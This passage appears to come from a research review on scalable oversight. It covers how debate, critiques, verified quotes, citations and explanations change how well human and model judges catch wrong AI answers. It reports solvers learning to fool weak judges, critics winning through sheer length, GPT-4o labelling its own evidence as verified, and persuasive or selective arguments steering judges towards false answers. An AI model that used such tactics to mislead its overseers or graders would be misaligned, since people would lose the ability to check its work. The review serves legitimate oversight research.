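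People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Afterwards they were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had also read the two arguments. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%. The planned test showed no significant benefit from the arguments, but in an exploratory analysis, people who had read them did better on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). If the two groups did equally well on the other questions, the four-point overall difference amounts to about 16 points on the quarter the model got wrong, where oversight matters.

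Recchia and colleagues also counted 72 cases in which a person was right although the model's original answer was wrong. We can use this count to work out how readily people accepted the model's answer, and compare that with the consultancies in two other studies. For the human consultants, the first figure assumes that half were honest.

| Adviser | Accepted when right (H) | Accepted when wrong (F) | d′ | c |
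|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, hidden stories (Michael and colleagues) | 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4, hidden stories (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |
| GPT-3.5, law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 82% | 63% | 0.60 | −0.62 |

The last two rows are very similar, even though one adviser was right half the time and the other three quarters of the time. In 20 of the 72 cases GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so people overruled it even less often than the table implies. People were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the hidden stories, where software had checked the quotes. They were also sceptical of GPT-4 there, so people don't always trust a single adviser too much.

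In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had far more time. Each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes to research each one online, and most earned at least $840. They all saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Domain experts had confirmed that every list for a wrong answer included at least one point likely to steer a non-expert towards the truth. Yet in both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

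A list of points to check is less specific than a critique, and the critiques studied by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues did help people find flaws. But finding more flaws isn't a gain in the sense used here, because a judge who sees more faults, some of them invented, may also reject more good answers, and a count of real flaws wouldn't measure that. Elasky and colleagues also note a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write better critiques but produce answers that are harder to criticise. Critiques will therefore keep helping people only if they improve faster than answers become harder to criticise.

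### Nine tasks with model judges

Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were that same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article that the arguing model could read. In five others, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, nothing was hidden from the judge. The remaining task combined text with images.

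Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with Gemma, the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1) and made Gemma worse. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro worse, but that judge was as strong as the debaters, so the result is weak evidence about oversight. On the task with images, debate made no significant difference.

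This split may explain some of the disagreement among the human studies. Michael and colleagues found a large benefit when they hid the text from judges, while Parrish and colleagues found none when they let judges skim it. People therefore seem to follow the same pattern as the models.

Kenton and colleagues also tested an adviser that picks its own answer, as it would in ordinary use. The adviser convinced the model judges about equally well whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones, and overall accuracy didn't consistently improve. Recchia and colleagues note that this resembles their own finding that showing people both sides helped mainly where the model's answer was wrong. Unlike the model judges, their participants did no worse where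 the model's answer was right. This is the closest match between a human-only and a model-only study, though it rests on an exploratory analysis.

### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues also hid nothing from the judge. They used competitive programming problems and abstract puzzles. One copy of a stronger model solved each problem, a second copy read the solution and chose whether to agree, and a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was right. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added olympiad mathematics.

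They score judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers with how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepted every answer from Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
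| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

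Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first five rows, but only the first four show a noticeable improvement over giving the judge the answer alone. In the fifth, consultancy lowered the score and debate did not. Debate beat consultancy partly because hearing the solver defend its work made some judges worse.

A single critique did about as well as a full debate, scoring higher in four comparisons and lower in four. On the code and puzzle pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. If the aim is only to label answers, the extra rounds are not worth paying for.

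Julian Michael, who led the study of human debaters, objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in balanced proportions, so debate might look better just by making judges less likely to accept answers. Elasky and colleagues replied with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It rose by 6 to 14 points in the first five rows, which would be unlikely if judges had only become less willing to accept answers. In the three code and puzzle pairings that benefited, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same.

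Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. They illustrate the second condition with two programming problems. In one, a program had to build a tree with a given total of subtree sizes, but it failed to reject some impossible totals. The judge accepted the program until the critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes needs a total of at least 5, so a request for a total of 3 should fail. The judge then traced that case through the code and changed its verdict. In the other, a critic correctly reported that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the report by citing a special case that was not in the code.

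The first condition is well supported, given how few pairings there are. The critic had a clear advantage over the judge in the three original pairings where debate helped, and almost none in the other two. A simpler explanation, that models verify better than they solve, can't account for this difference because models did so in all five pairings.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Reviewers read transcripts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. On code, gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, while Qwen3.5-35B did so in nearly all of both. These rates cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct, so they don't show what the judges did when the critic misled them. The 2026 post gives the judges' recall, roughly the share of answers they labelled correctly, according to whether the critic was right:

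| Stronger model / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Qwen3.5-35B, the judge that seemed to check almost everything, had the largest drop. Some of the drop would happen anyway, because questions that defeat the critic are usually harder for the judge too. Elasky and colleagues warn against comparing the rows for the same reason. But they also conclude that the judges are "likely just rubber stamping", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that checking makes debate work. With a good critic, a judge that simply went along would gain about as much as one that checked, until the critic started to make mistakes or lie.

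Still, a judge can reach the wrong verdict even when a debater argues well. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged and traced 11 of the mistakes to the judge's reasoning, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw.

None of the human studies measured whether the critic was a better classifier than the judge. The closest test of human checking is the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which people checked for 20 minutes and still did no better than if they had deferred.

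### Do short arguments suit models but not people?

Studies with only one kind of judge seem to show that more rounds help human judges but not model judges, though the studies also differ in many other ways. Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people, while Michael and colleagues found that longer debates did. Model judges did as well with one round as with three in the tests by Kenton and colleagues, and got nearly all the benefit from one critique in those by Elasky and colleagues. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, likewise found judges equally accurate after one round and two.

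| Study | Judges | Who wrote the arguments | What the judge could consult | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 crowdworkers | Freelancers | The whole story, for 90 seconds | Story and excerpts |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 selected freelancers | Freelancers | The whole story, for up to 5 minutes | Story and excerpts |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly experienced debaters | The same people, or GPT-4 | Quotes and live questions | Consultancy |
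| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 people recruited online | A model | A conversation with a model | Conversation alone |
| Kenton and colleagues | 4 models | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Quotes, or the full question | Consultancy and no help |
| Elasky and colleagues | 5 models | Stronger models | The full problem and answer | Consultancy and answer alone |

Some of these differences probably matter little. Parrish and colleagues tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot and found almost no effect. They paid crowdworkers 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a right answer, while Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard. That difference probably also matters little, since Recchia and colleagues found that telling people about a bonus changed nothing. Question difficulty is more likely to matter. Michael and colleagues kept only questions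 that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quote would rarely be enough to answer them.

The differences in baseline and in access to the story are more serious. Parrish and colleagues tested what arguments add for a judge who already has the excerpts and can skim the story, while Michael and colleagues tested what an opponent adds for a judge who has neither. A format could easily pass the second test and fail the first, even with the same number of rounds.

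"One round" also means different things in different studies. In the one-round study by Parrish and colleagues, the writers never saw each other's arguments. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic reads the answer before commenting on it, so a single critique is a reply. One round can also be long, since a critique can be longer than a whole exchange between people limited to 500 characters each.

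The most direct evidence about people comes from the two-round study, where the same judges answered before and after reading the replies and did no better after reading them. The model studies found the same. Michael and colleagues report that in 25% of the debates people misjudged, the judge had stopped after one round, but judges presumably also stopped early when the answer was obvious. The one-round arguments that Recchia and colleagues used seem to have helped people catch the model's errors.

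A second round added little for either human or model judges, so the evidence, if anything, points to a similarity between them. It doesn't support a rule that short arguments fail people but suit models. The evidence for people is weak because it comes from 16 judges who could also read the story.

It may not hold for models during training either. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as the judge awarding points. When they weakened the judge further, its verdicts stayed more accurate if the solver could reply to the critic. Critiques had to be short, but for a different reason. Without a word limit, the critic learned to write at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. The crowdworkers in the one-round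 study also slightly favoured longer arguments, by about 1.2 percentage points per ten extra words.

### Training a model to judge as people do

Researchers could train models to judge as people do rather than rely on ordinary models to do so. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that, for the sake of speed, their team was looking into training its model judges to be better proxies for human judges. The team still expected to use human judges when aligning a real system, and wanted much more validation before replacing them with a model.

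In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues used a publicly available model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge and left it unchanged throughout. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without one as the solver learned to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that a human overseer might fail in different ways, since their judge and solver have similar designs and training data. But if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, a model judge is the right one to study.

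Michael and colleagues, much like Irving and colleagues, suggested training a model judge on human verdicts instead of the true answers. They worried that the model might otherwise rely on its own knowledge instead of the debate. A judge trained on human verdicts would have to repeat people's mistakes as well as their successes, so it should be scored on how well it predicts human verdicts on debates it hasn't seen, not on accuracy. Debates in which people chose the wrong answer are especially important for this test.

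## Verified quotes and citations

In the reading-comprehension studies by Parrish and colleagues, excerpts from the story made people more accurate, but arguments about those excerpts didn't. Quotes may therefore account for much of the benefit attributed to debate. A quote shows the judge the source's words, while a citation, such as a numbered link, only gives their location. A judge can weigh what the source says, or can treat the presence of a quote or link as a sign that the answer is reliable.

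### What the software checks

In the hidden-story experiments by Khan and colleagues, debaters put tags around passages they offered as quotes. Software searched the story for an exact match to each tagged passage, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labelled the passage verified if it found one and unverified if it didn't. The software didn't check untagged quotes, which counted as unverified. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

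GopherCite, the system built by Menick and colleagues, prevents false quotes instead of flagging them. Without this safeguard, its largest model still got about a quarter of its quotes wrong after the first round of training.

Either way, the judge learns only that the words are in the source. Because the first method ignores punctuation, a debater could turn a character's question into a statement and still get the green label. A more serious problem is that the model chooses which passages to show. The consultants who misled people in Khan and colleagues' study often quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. They suggest adding an opponent who looks for quotes against the claim, as a second debater does.

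Some true answers also have no good quote to support them. Menick and colleagues point out that to support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to list every president's occupations. This affected debates too. Khan and colleagues thought the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26% of the debates that people misjudged. A judge who relies on quotes will tend to favour whichever answer is easier to support with them, even if it is false.

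### Quotes with and without arguments

To test how much the quotes contributed, Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, quotes alone, arguments alone or both. In debate and in consultancy, it was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. They argue that without quotes, a model defending the wrong answer can make things up, and that even with quotes, any added prose makes the wrong answer more persuasive.

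They kept the arguments in their main experiments anyway, because quotes with arguments are a more natural format for human readers. They never gave people the quotes alone, so we don't know how much the arguments contributed to the 88% accuracy that people reached with debate.

What developers should show human overseers depends partly on whether people judge as well from quotes alone as from quotes with arguments. If they did, most of debate's benefit would come from seeing two opposing selections of evidence, and developers could drop the arguments. If people did worse with quotes alone, the arguments would be helping people while harming the model judge, and the model judge's ranking of the two formats would not hold for people.

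The closest human evidence, from Parrish and colleagues, agrees with the model result, but their judges could also skim the story. Someone who has never seen the story may need an argument just to work out who the characters in a quote are. Quotes alone may well rank above quotes with arguments for people too, but confirming this would require a test in which the judges can't see the story.

### Whether judges use the label

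A label helps only if the judge uses it, and Khan and colleagues' model judges at first did not use the labels, despite explicit instructions to do so. The researchers tested this by altering the labels in debates on 150 questions, for example by marking one debater's genuine quotes as unverified. With the early instructions, accuracy was about the same whichever debater's labels they altered. With the rewritten instructions, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were marked unverified and low when the right side's were.

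Khan and colleagues consider this a success because the judge now penalises fake quotes. But the wording of the quotes had not changed, so the judge was responding only to the label. That is fine when reliable software assigns the label, but it would be dangerous in a debate like those about COVID-19, where GPT-4o marked its own evidence as verified. Khan and colleagues didn't repeat the test with people, who might also trust a green highlight without asking where it came from.

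### Whether quotes make answers easier to check

GopherCite was an early attempt to make quotes useful to ordinary readers. Paid raters saw each answer with its quote and judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to show it was true. The best versions met both criteria on 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation.

Part of this success came from a model judge, a smaller model that Menick and colleagues trained on about 33,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. It was shown only what the raters saw. When it picked the best of 64 drafts on the factual questions, the share of answers that people approved rose from 50% to 80%. A model trained on human ratings can therefore predict fairly well which quoted answers people will accept.

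Answers that raters accept can still be false. Menick and colleagues also tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Raters called 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% of them were truthful. At least 62% of the approved answers were therefore false, even if raters approved every truthful one. One answer said that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and quoted the company's slogan as support.

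The raters' comments suggest that they knew some of these claims weren't literally true but accepted them anyway, although the instructions said to reject an answer they knew to be false. They seem to have checked whether the quote matched the answer, which is easier than judging whether the answer was true. The study also had no comparison in which raters judged the answers without quotes or an answer key, so it can't show whether quotes helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

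Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured how long it takes people to check citations. They had GPT-4 write answers made almost entirely of quotes, then rewrite each one in several versions, including one that paraphrased the quotes, one that condensed them, and one that added new information. Thirty-one online workers then timed themselves deciding whether the cited passages supported everything in a sentence. No worker checked the same question in two versions, so nobody could save time by remembering the sources.

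Paraphrasing alone increased checking time by more than 40%. Checking took up to three times as long when a system wrote its answer first and looked for sources afterwards. Part of that increase may come from the number of citations, since this system averaged 3.14 citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.19 for the quoted answers. But the number of citations can't explain all of it, because answers from Google's Gemini had only one citation per sentence and still took longer to check than the quoted answers.

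The freer answers were also less well supported. Citations fully supported only 43.4% of sentences from the system that searched for sources afterwards and 15.0% of those from the 2024 version of Gemini. Yet the workers generally found freer answers more fluent and more useful. If developers train models on ratings like these without checking the sources, they will push models away from the answers that are easiest to verify.

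Worledge and colleagues had no answer key for the workers' verdicts, so their study shows that quotes make checking faster, but not that they make it more accurate. Some of the time saved was also in comparing quoted sentences with their sources, which software can do better because it is mostly matching words. The verification software already does this, but a person is needed to decide whether a quote is misleading in context.

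### Citations that people don't check

Readers can check a citation by following it, but few are willing to. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links relevant to the answer, while others saw links the researchers had taken at random from other people's questions.

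People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%), and checking meant only holding the mouse over the citation number to see a web address, which is a much weaker test than reading the page.

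People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, even though the two kinds of citation looked the same until someone checked them. Of the people who saw citations, 42% checked at least one during the experiment, and those who found an irrelevant link may have become suspicious of later answers too. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people who saw no citations did.

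Checking was also associated with lower trust overall. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people monitor what they don't trust. If so, a button that makes sources easier to open might do little for the readers who most need to check them, because they already believe the answer. But this finding is correlational, and seeing a bad source can also cause distrust.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) also supports the main finding. In a preregistered, randomised experiment on a sample representative of the US population, links and citations increased trust in AI search results even when they were incorrect or invented. Because the researchers assigned the designs at random, this is stronger evidence of cause than a study of users' choices.

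*Search Arena* (2025), which analysed users' choices between pairs of AI search answers, found a similar pattern. Citations that supported a claim and irrelevant ones predicted users' preferences almost equally well (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, though readers who had followed the links would presumably have marked those answers down.

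Expert readers may be more careful. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' choices between answers to scientific questions and found that they clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. The number of citations influenced them much less than it did users in *Search Arena*. These researchers were used to working with references and could recognise some sources without opening them, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how the public reads a chatbot's links.

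### What makes a source convincing to a model

Models respond to different features of a source. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that gave opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for each side and recorded which side its answer took. They repeated this with many pairs, in both orders, to find how often the model sided with each paragraph. They then edited paragraphs and compared the effect with that of a control edit, which only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

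Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect and sometimes made a paragraph less convincing to the models. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question made it more convincing. That line adds no evidence, so the models were treating relevance as support. Wan and colleagues conclude that features that matter to people have little effect on models' judgments, but they took the evidence about people from earlier research instead of showing people the same paragraphs.

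Ignoring references isn't always a mistake. The models were told to use only the text provided and couldn't look anything up, so a reference gave them little basis for judgment. The people in Ding and colleagues' experiment could have checked their links but mostly trusted them without doing so.

Those models were from 2023, but *What Gets Cited* (2026) found a similar order of priorities in six models choosing which source to cite. Across 252,000 trials, the strongest influences were whether the source matched the topic, its price information, how recent it was and its position. Signs of trustworthiness had a smaller effect, and formatting had almost none.

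The name attached to a statement can still strongly affect how it is judged. In an earlier study, 10,195 people in 24 countries read meaningless but profound-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru, and found the scientist more credible. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) repeated the task with language models, which rated the guru as more credible. In the most extreme case, two models gave the scientist's statements the lowest possible score every time and the guru's between 4 and 7 out of 7.

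The models seem to have based their ratings on whether the words suited the speaker. The guru was rated less credible when using the language of physics, while the scientist's rating changed little. A model judge may therefore be sensitive to authority but rank authorities differently from people.

### Checking a source against a claim

Model judges do much better when the task is to read a passage and decide whether it supports a claim. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems that cite the passages they retrieve. The two disagreed mainly about partial support. Another person then reassessed cases of disagreement and sided more often with GPT-4o than with the original human judge. Some human errors came from careless reading, such as marking a fully supported claim as unsupported.

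More recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people labelled whether sources supported claims made by AI search systems, and agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with one of them on 80% to 90% of a larger sample and with the other on 90% to 95%. Many of GPT-5.2's disagreements arose because it was stricter. It flagged 12 claims that the first person considered supported, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to call borderline claims overstated.

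Agreement in the COVID-19 debates was much lower, at 68%. The models and tasks differ, but a model is probably a better stand-in for a person when judging whether a passage supports a claim than when judging whether the claim is true. Prior beliefs have less influence on the first judgment. That judgment is also narrower. As the Red Bull answer shows, a model that checked support perfectly would still approve a false claim if the source contained it.

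### The same citations in front of people and models

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with four language models on the same pairs of answers, 12,249 from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA. ResearchQA's human judges had doctorates or were studying for them. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when it exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on a given feature. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

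| | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied sources (SciArena) | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations (SciArena) | −3.5 | −2.1 | – | – | −12.8 |
| More varied sources (ResearchQA) | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | – | – |
| More citations (ResearchQA) | −6.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Citations that don't match the reference list (ResearchQA) | −10.1 | – | – | – | – |

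Both kinds of judge favoured answers that drew on a variety of sources. The clearest difference is in the last row, where people penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the list at the end and the models showed no significant penalty. Only people could open the sources, but a citation number with no entry in the list is visible without opening them. But the smaller collection may have been too small to detect a modest effect in the models, and all these figures are correlations.

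Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on the models alone, in which they damaged one answer's reference list but left its text unchanged. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made all four models 6 to 20 points less likely to choose that answer. Attaching the wrong web address to each title, so that the links no longer led to the listed sources, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points.

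The models also penalised false past years more than future years, even though the latter are obviously impossible. If they were checking whether the references were valid, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps a random past year made a source look out of date. Either way, the models were responding partly to how the references looked.

Human and model judges therefore both read sources for their content and treat them as signs of reliability. The excerpts in Parrish and colleagues' study made people more accurate, which requires reading them, and the randomised search experiment shows that links raise people's trust even when the links are wrong. GPT-4-Turbo judged best from quotes alone, and newer models are good at checking passages. The evidence that models also treat sources as signs of reliability comes from the altered labels and reference lists, though Wan and colleagues' results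 suggest that simply adding references isn't enough to persuade models.

If links raise trust in right and wrong answers alike, they make people more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The studies of trust didn't measure this directly, because participants reported how much they trusted an answer, not whether they thought it was right. Still, the studies are a good reason for designers to put the decisive passage next to the claim instead of behind a link. For a model judge, the equivalent is to supply the cited text along with the answer, as Hou and colleagues also recommend, so that the model doesn't have to rely on the reference list.

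## Explanations and the readiness to accept wrong answers

A one-sided explanation gives only the reasons for an answer. Like a citation, it can make a judge more willing to accept the answer without helping the judge tell whether it is right. Explanations mostly make model judges more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. They have this effect on people too, but they can also help people tell right answers from wrong ones when they supply facts that people lack.

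### Fourteen models and a fixed answer

Cai and colleagues tested model judges by changing only the explanation. They had GPT-5.4 mini answer 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. It got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen models then judged each answer while seeing the image, choosing one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

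In the baseline, the judge saw no explanation. In other versions, it saw a plain justification written after the answer, the reasoning trace that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with the answer, or an argument rewritten to be persuasive. One control used an empty explanation, a stock paragraph about examining the image carefully, with no specific content. The other used a mismatched explanation, a reasoning trace for a different question in the same field.

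| Explanation | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | +0.04 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 88.3% | 71.4% | +0.09 | −0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | +0.06 | −0.39 |
| Empty | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Mismatched | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.05 | +0.95 |

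Judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when the explanation was plausible. Discriminability rose for about half of the judges and fell for the rest. The 95% interval for its average change with plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest improvement is still possible. Most of the damage did not show up in overall accuracy, and Gemma 3-27B became more accurate overall even though it caught 8 to 10 points fewer of the wrong answers.

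Judges also reversed many firm rejections. They accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation when a plausible one was added. With the empty explanation they accepted 10%, which gives an idea of how often a verdict changes for no good reason.

The controls suggest that extra text leads judges to accept an answer only when the text gives reasons for that particular answer. With mismatched explanations, judges rejected far more answers, including right ones, so they could detect when an explanation didn't fit the answer. They were much worse at detecting when an explanation fitted the answer but not the image.

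Persuasive technique added nothing on average. Cai and colleagues used 41 techniques, including compliments, time pressure and threats, and had three models rate how much rhetoric each technique produced. These ratings did not correlate with how much each technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats, rated highest for rhetoric, lowered it by 15.2 points, and a dense presentation of information, rated lowest, lowered it by 14.4. Developers therefore can't solve this problem just by training models to avoid manipulative language.

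Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, didn't become readier to accept answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter when any text was added, even the empty explanation, and the content of the text made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising by 0.22 to 0.50. But its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the empty explanation, so the reasons given can't explain all of the gain. On a separate set of questions about objects in everyday scenes, Luna rejected slightly fewer wrong answers when plain justifications were added, 71% compared with 75%.

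Stronger judges seem to be less swayed by explanations. When explanations were shown, the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points for the eight open-source judges and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. Being able to answer the question only partly protects a judge. On 70 easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive arguments still lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to about 77%.

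All the judges ran with the least reasoning their developers allow. When six open-source models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points without reasoning. These models are fairly small, though, and a frontier model using its full reasoning might do much better.

The study doesn't include human verdicts on these answers. Four people reviewed 60 of the items, but only to check that the question was clear, the answer key was correct, and the explanation was readable and coherent. They gave the plausible explanations 4.5 out of 5 for coherence and the controls 1.9. People would probably find the plausible explanations well written, but we don't know whether they would believe them. People might do better than models on some questions. Plain justifications did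 the most damage, 21 points, on pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there, and a person can often settle such a question by looking.

### What explanations do to people

Human studies often report people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. For true-or-false questions, we can calculate d′ and c from these two figures if we count people as accepting the AI's verdict whenever their own matches it. The same calculation works for people who never saw the AI's verdict, which gives a baseline.

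In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to mark claims as true or false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to be hard to verify. Each participant judged 20 claims in one of five formats. ChatGPT wrote the explanations using ten Wikipedia passages and was right 78% of the time.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check individual sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotes, written out its reasoning and reached a verdict. Different groups of about 70 people saw different parts of this output, and all of them could also search online. The figures below cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where it was right 60.5% of the time. Values marked ≈ are estimates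 from the study's regression coefficients and overall accuracies.

| What people saw | Right verdicts accepted (H) | Wrong verdicts accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Si and colleagues** | | | | |
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
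| **Jain and colleagues** | | | | |
| Sentence only | 71.3% | 38.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 36.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Verdict and confidence | ≈78% | ≈47% | ≈0.8 | ≈−0.3 |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | ≈54% | ≈0.9 | ≈−0.5 |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | ≈56% | ≈0.9 | ≈−0.6 |
| Outputs for both sides | ≈69% | ≈42% | ≈0.7 | ≈−0.1 |

In the study by Si and colleagues, people were about as accurate with explanations as with passages (74% and 73%) and faster, taking 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, only 35% of their verdicts were right, compared with 49% when people saw only the claim. With 16 people per format, each of these figures is based on roughly 70 judgements and could easily be off by several points.

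Explanations did improve people's discriminability there, from 0.25 to 0.74, probably because they passed on information from Wikipedia while the comparison group saw only the claim. In the study by Jain and colleagues, where everyone could search, the fact-checker's full output hardly changed discriminability but made people accept many more of its wrong verdicts.

Search results and quotes were the only format that significantly raised people's overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%, and people accepted no more wrong verdicts with them than without help. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged best from quotes alone, but left open whether people would too. The DeepMind results suggest that people may also do better when a model supplies evidence without its own conclusions, although their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher with quotes alone than with quotes, reasoning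 and a verdict.

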